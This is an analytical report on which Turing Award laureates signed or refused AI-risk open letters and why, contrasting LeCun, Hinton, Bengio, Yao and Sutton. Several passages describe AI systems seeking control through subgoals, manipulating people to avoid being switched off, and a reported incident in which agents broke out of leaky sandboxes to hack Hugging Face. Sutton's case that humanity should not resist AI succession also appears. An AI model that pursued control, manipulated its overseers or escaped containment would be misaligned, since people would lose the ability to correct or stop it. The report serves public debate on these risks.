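Yao's signature in support of a prohibition on superintelligence makes it hard to argue that only Westerners worry about losing control of AI. He heads Tsinghua's College of AI and the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute, and Fortune described him as the mentor of some of China's most successful technology entrepreneurs. His signature therefore bears, in a way that Bengio's and Hinton's cannot, on the common argument that China would ignore any Western limit on AI and take the lead.

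Zhang Peng of Zhipu also signed the superintelligence statement. Carnegie Endowment (2025) described the founding of CnAISDA, a Chinese association for AI safety and development, as a significant victory for a group in China that had long warned of catastrophic risks. Xi Jinping said in 2026 that countries must keep refining measures "to forestall loss of control", according to *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), a memo from MIRI, an American institute that favours international limits on AI.

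None of this shows that China would accept a prohibition. Xi's words are equally consistent with ordinary regulation, and Yao signed as an individual. Yao's scientific authority also differs from Hinton's and Bengio's, because he won the award for theoretical computer science, including the foundations of cryptography, rather than for building learning systems.

Yao signed all five IDAIS statements and the superintelligence statement, and co-wrote the Science paper. He and Bengio are also on the steering committee of a report on AI safety research by Casper and Mindermann (2026), in *Singapore Consensus 2026*. Yao's only known comment on any of the statements is the mild one from Ditchley Park. His signatures show that he repeatedly supported international limits on AI, but not how likely he thinks a catastrophe is.

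### The red lines call and later statements

Five laureates signed the *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, which three research and policy groups launched at the United Nations on 22 September 2025. Its signers urge governments to agree on enforceable international limits by the end of 2026, but do not specify them. Bengio, Hinton, Yao and Sifakis are on the featured list. Barto is on the longer list in Global Call for AI Red Lines' *Individual Signatories*, outside the group of initial signatories. This is his first known signature on such a statement since he received the award. The launch announcement, Global Call for AI Red Lines' *Former Heads of State, Nobel Laureates, and Thought Leaders Urge International Agreement* (2025), lists only Bengio and Yao under the Turing Award, because the organisers put Hinton with the Nobel laureates.

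No Turing laureate's signature can be confirmed on either the Pro-Human AI Declaration or the Rome Declaration of July 2026. FLI published the Pro-Human AI Declaration in March 2026, and in it a broad coalition demands that AI serve humanity and not replace it. *Nobel Laureates Call for Slowing AI, Nuclear Arms Races* (Clarke, 2026) reports that the Rome Declaration's signers, Nobel laureates and other experts, asked for a treaty against "reckless integration" of AI in nuclear weapons operations. Hinton has a Nobel Prize as well as a Turing Award, but that alone doesn't show that he signed the Rome Declaration.

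## Which laureates declined to sign, and what reasons did they give?

Only two laureates, LeCun and Hinton, are known to have publicly refused to sign a statement on AI risk, and both refused the pause letter. LeCun rejected its premise, while Hinton shared many of its concerns but thought nobody could make a pause happen. Other laureates did not sign some of the statements, but none is known to have publicly refused. LeCun did not sign the later statements either, and although he isn't known to have publicly refused them, his opinions leave little doubt that he would have.

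| Laureate | Statement | Evidence | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeCun | pause letter | his own tweet, later deleted | public refusal |
| Hinton | pause letter | interviews in May 2023, partly in reporters' words | public refusal |
| LeCun | extinction statement | not on the list; ridiculed the idea two weeks later | absence, with known disagreement |
| LeCun | superintelligence statement | not among the announced names; no known comment on the text | absence, with known disagreement |
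| Sutton | all three | name not found; no known comment | absence |
| Pearl, Cerf, Patterson | all three | names not found; no known comment | absence |

### LeCun and the pause letter

LeCun's name was on the pause letter when it first came out, but he had not signed it. Vice's *The Open Letter to Stop ‘Dangerous’ AI Race Is a Huge Mess* reported that the early list included people impersonating LeCun, Sam Altman and the Chinese president Xi Jinping. Altman's and Bill Gates's names were at the top of the list before the press embargo ended. Pirate Wires' *"Ja Rule" "Signed" The AI Open Letter Today* reported that FLI's Anthony Aguirre confirmed both signatures were fake.

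FLI removed the false names and stopped displaying new signatures while its staff checked them. It also told Vice that it had verified all signatories through direct communication. That can't be true of the first version, which included the false names, though it may be true of the corrected list.

LeCun responded on Twitter: "Nope. I did not sign this letter. I disagree with its premise." Deborah Yao (2023) quoted the tweet on 30 March in *Musk, Wozniak Support Pausing the Training of ‘Powerful’ AI* and added that he later deleted it. His reason for deleting it is unknown. He may have thought the correction unnecessary once the false signature was gone, and nothing he has said since suggests that he changed his mind.

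The second half of the tweet matters more than the denial because it shows what he thought of the letter. He didn't specify which premise he meant, but his later remarks suggest it was the idea that AI was close to outsmarting people.

### Hinton and the pause letter

Hinton still worked for Google in March 2023. *Geoffrey Hinton, Neural Network Pioneer, on Artificial Intelligence*, a forum post that quotes the New York Times, gives his first explanation for not signing, which was that he did not want to criticise Google or other companies publicly until he had quit. He also did not sign a second letter that spring, from the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society.

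Hinton gave a different reason to the American broadcaster NPR. Allyn (2023) reported in *'The godfather of AI' sounds alarm about potential dangers of AI* that Hinton "refused to sign the letter because it didn't make sense to him". "Refused" is Allyn's word, but Hinton himself explained that the research would happen in China if it did not happen in the West, because the gains in productivity were so large.

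Hinton's job at Google probably explains his silence in March better than his doubts that a pause was feasible. He also did not sign the AAAI letter, and those doubts cannot explain that, because the letter called for collaboration on the promise and risks of AI, not for a pause. But he kept rejecting a pause after he left Google, so the doubts were real too.

In early May, Geoffrey Hinton told Reuters that a pause was "utterly unrealistic" (Daniel 2023, *The ‘godfather of A.I.’ says his technology is a bigger threat*). At a conference that week, he said that stopping AI development might be rational but that it was naive to expect it, because Google had to compete with Microsoft, the United States had to compete with China, and AI had obvious benefits in medicine (Brown, *Why neural net pioneer Geoffrey Hinton is sounding the alarm on AI*).

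On 1 May Fortune (2023) quoted Hinton as saying that companies should not scale up further "until they have understood whether they can control it", which is close to what the pause letter asked for. He apparently wanted that outcome but did not believe a letter could bring it about.

By the time the extinction statement came out on 30 May, neither obstacle remained, because he had left Google and the statement did not call for a pause. On 5 May he had tweeted that development should continue, but that people should "put comparable resources into making sure it's safe". He could therefore sign the extinction statement without changing his mind about a pause.

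His signature on the superintelligence statement is harder to reconcile with what he said in 2023. If China would have kept working through a six-month pause, it is unclear why it would respect a prohibition with no end date. Hinton gave part of an answer in the talk that Brown reported, where he said that an AI takeover would be bad for every country, so "we're all in the same boat" and ought to be able to cooperate on preventing it. On that view, countries will compete to build useful AI, but none gains from a system that nobody controls. However, a government may not know in advance whether anyone will be able to control the system it is building.

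Some later coverage wrongly implies that Hinton signed the pause letter. ITPro's *Who is Yann LeCun?*, for example, contrasts LeCun, who did not sign it, with "his Turing co-winners", though of the two, only Bengio had signed.

### LeCun after the pause letter

The Decoder noted on the day the extinction statement was published that LeCun and Meta, where he was then chief AI scientist, were missing from the list of signatories. Fortune (2023) reported that nobody from Meta had signed. LeCun's absence could therefore reflect the company's position as well as his own, though he soon made his own position clear.

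Two weeks later, at a press event in Paris, he called the idea that AI poses a grave threat to humanity "preposterously ridiculous" (Taylor 2023, *Almost half of CEOs fear A.I. could destroy humanity*). This is strong evidence that he disagreed with the extinction statement, but it doesn't show that he refused to sign it, because he did not say that he had declined or that anyone had asked him.

There is less evidence about the superintelligence statement of October 2025. The Decoder's *The AI Pause group is back with another warning about superintelligence* presents LeCun as a dissenter, but the remark it cites was about Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic. LeCun had called Amodei "intellectually dishonest" for warning of the dangers of AI while building it. There is no known comment by LeCun on the statement itself.

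He does not object to open letters in general. He signed all three of FLI's early statements, and in autumn 2023 he joined an open letter to President Biden. ITPro quotes its warning that AI should not "be under the control of a select few corporate entities".

### LeCun's argument

LeCun accepts that machines will eventually outsmart people. In Paris he said there was "no question" about it, but that it would take many years. He disagrees with Hinton and Bengio about how close such machines are, how people will make them safe, and who will control them in the meantime.

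**Current systems lack what human-level intelligence needs.** In July 2025 LeCun said that large language models, the systems behind chatbots, lack four abilities: understanding the physical world, persistent memory, reasoning and planning. Digital Watch's *Steering the future of AI* (2025) also records his objection that these models spend a fixed amount of computation on each response. He often points out that a 17-year-old can learn to drive with 20 hours of practice, while millions of hours of recorded driving have not produced a machine that can drive by imitation. He concludes that researchers are still "missing something big", according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *LeCun Questions Superintelligence Hype*.

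If he is right, pausing the training of larger language models would delay a useful product without making anyone safer, because a dangerous system would have to come from a different design.

**LeCun argues that engineers make a machine safe while they develop it.** Taylor reports that he compared AI with the turbojet. Nobody in 1930 could have explained how to make a turbojet safe, because nobody had invented it yet, but turbojets became extremely reliable. LeCun expects AI to run in a data centre "with an off switch", and says that if a design turns out to be unsafe, "you just don't build it". He thinks people who fear that AI would want to take over are projecting human nature onto machines.

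**Restrictions would concentrate control.** LeCun favours open models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. He told the Paris audience that it would be a mistake to keep research "under lock and key". ITPro also quotes him as claiming that "fear mongering" serves regulatory capture, in which established companies shape the rules to shut out competitors. This argument doesn't depend on the other two, since someone could expect powerful AI soon and still think it more dangerous if three companies control it than if thousands do.

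### Where Hinton and Bengio disagree

Hinton had addressed the charge of projection a month before LeCun made it in Paris. In the talk that Brown reported, he agreed that AI has no inborn motives such as hunger. But he worried that someone would let AI systems set their own subgoals, the intermediate steps towards a goal, and that the systems would find "getting more control" useful for almost anything, even without a human lust for power. He thought an off switch might not help, because an AI much cleverer than people could manipulate them: "they can certainly get us to pull levers".

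Bengio reached a similar view. DW summarised four ways he thought an AI could come to pursue goals that clash with human interests. A malicious person could give it such a goal, its makers could specify a goal badly, it could adopt harmful subgoals, or competition between AI systems could favour the more selfish ones. Only the last involves something like an animal's drive to survive, and selection would produce that drive.

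Bengio and LeCun also argued this in person at the Munk Debate in Toronto in June 2023. Hinton's best-known direct reply to LeCun, on Twitter, was that LeCun could call the risk of a takeover tiny only by giving almost no weight to the many equally qualified people who disagreed. That is a good reason for LeCun to be less certain, but it doesn't identify an error in his argument, and it applies equally to anyone who is sure of catastrophe.

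LeCun did not sign the pause letter and Bengio did, though both fear concentration of power. Bengio signed partly because of that fear, and he wanted governments to regulate AI companies, whereas LeCun expects regulation to entrench them.

### LeCun's position in 2026

LeCun left Meta in late 2025 and founded AMI Labs, which raised $1.03 billion to build "world models", according to Capacity's *‘Don’t listen to CEOs’* (2026). These systems learn to predict how the world will respond to an action. He now has a financial interest in the claim that language models are a dead end. He made that claim before he founded the company, but his own warning that chief executives "have a vested interest" in the products they sell fairly applies to him too.

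LeCun has not changed his view of the danger. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models. LeCun told Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, that such incidents were "totally preventable". He said that the agents had done what people asked of them and that the sandboxes meant to contain them were "leaky and horribly designed".

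LeCun may well be right about the cause, but his explanation weakens his own case. His turbojet comparison assumes that builders test carefully and abandon unsafe designs, yet he said that one of the world's leading AI companies failed to contain its own agents and that many labs lack a basic understanding of cybersecurity. Hinton's point about competition would explain this, because a company that fears falling behind has a reason not to wait for a better sandbox.

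In Seoul on 12 October, LeCun argued against slowing AI development, according to the Korean news report *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박* (박, 2026). He called an AI takeover science fiction and said that, with proper safety standards, developing AI is safer than building jets. He said progress comes gradually and in separate fields, so he does not expect an all-powerful system to appear suddenly. *AI pioneer sees Korea's role in developing world model* (Nam, 2026) reports that, at another event in the city, he repeated that language models do not reliably understand physical laws or foresee the consequences of actions.

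In Seoul he said that current AI only reproduces knowledge people have already accumulated, except in mathematics and software development. The exceptions are a notable concession, because in 2025 he had listed reasoning among the things language models lack, and mathematics is a nearly pure test of reasoning. The exception for software matters more, because AI that can do original work on software can help build its successors. The IDAIS scientists had that in mind when they drew their red line on self-improvement. A system also doesn't need to understand the physical world to break into a computer network.

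LeCun's third argument has become the most prominent. *LeCun blasts Fable and Mythos bans* (Kitson, 2026) reports that in June he compared an American block on foreigners' access to two Anthropic models with a ban on the printing press. On 22 November he accused Amodei of "hyping the dangers so that open models would be made illegal", in a post quoted in *Yann LeCun Calls Anthropic's Dario Amodei a 'Medieval Obscurantist' in Open-Weights Feud* (Faisal, 2026). Anthropic says it never sought a ban.

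LeCun traced the habit to GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI at first withheld in 2019 because it feared the model could be used to mass-produce deception. Amodei was then a research executive there. In tests by Cornell researchers, the full version's output scored 6.91 for credibility on a ten-point scale, against 6.72 for a model half its size that OpenAI had already released, according to 观察者网's *图灵奖得主锐评Anthropic掌门人* (2026), a Chinese news report. OpenAI therefore gained little by withholding the largest version, which gives LeCun some support, but this is much weaker evidence about models seven years newer.

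LeCun also doesn't answer Amodei's actual argument in the post. In the 2023 Senate testimony that provoked LeCun, Amodei said that a company can monitor a model it hosts and cut off a user, but can do neither once it has released the model openly. That is true whatever Amodei's motives were. LeCun would need to show that the benefits of open release outweigh the loss of that control, and his case for spreading power more widely is at least the start of that argument.

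### Sutton

Sutton signed the 2015 weapons letter, but he is not known to have said anything about signing or declining the pause letter, the extinction statement or the superintelligence statement. His published views make him unlikely to sign the superintelligence statement.

In a 2023 talk titled "AI Succession", he argued that people should prepare for AI to succeed humanity and should not resist it. He set out his reasoning in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in 2025:

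1. Humanity has no single authority that could decide how the world should be run.
2. Researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works.
3. They will not stop at the human level.
4. Over time, the most intelligent beings will gain resources and power.

Sutton concluded that succession, by AI or by people whom AI has enhanced, is inevitable. The first step of his argument is close to Hinton's reason for thinking a pause unrealistic. If the argument works, it shows only that succession will happen, not that people should welcome it. Sutton is hopeful about it, however, and suggests that people could regard such AI as their offspring.

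Hinton considers the same future possible but dreads it. In the talk that Brown reported, he said it was "quite conceivable that humanity is just a passing phase in the evolution of intelligence", which he meant as the worst case. There is no known direct reply from Hinton or Bengio to Sutton's argument, but the disagreement is plainly about values as much as forecasts.

In July 2026 Sutton left Keen, programmer John Carmack's AI company, to found Oak Lab (Constantin, 2026, *Richard Sutton leaves Carmack to start his own AI lab*). That month he gave a talk in Shanghai on cultivating superintelligence through reinforcement learning. Under his proposed design, the AI would define its own subproblems and learn skills for solving them entirely by itself, according to a Chinese report (胡, 2026, *图灵奖得主理查德·萨顿：AI要像婴儿般自主进化*). This is very close to the ability that Hinton feared someone would build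 into AI. Sutton said the design was not yet workable and that human-level AI might take 5, 10 or even 20 years.

Sutton does acknowledge some risk. He told reporters in Shanghai that openness about advanced research reduces the danger of misuse (金, 2026, *重磅｜对话强化学习之父萨顿*), a position closer to LeCun's than to Bengio's. His absence from the call to prohibit superintelligence should not be counted as a refusal unless he says it is one, though he would have an obvious reason not to sign, since he is raising money to build superintelligence.

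### Other laureates

Judea Pearl, Vint Cerf and David Patterson are not known to have publicly refused to sign. Pearl won the 2011 award for work on probabilistic and causal reasoning, Cerf shared the 2004 award for the design of the internet's basic protocols, and Patterson shared the 2017 award for computer architecture. The lack of a known refusal is weak evidence that they never refused, since a remark in an interview or on social media is easy to miss.
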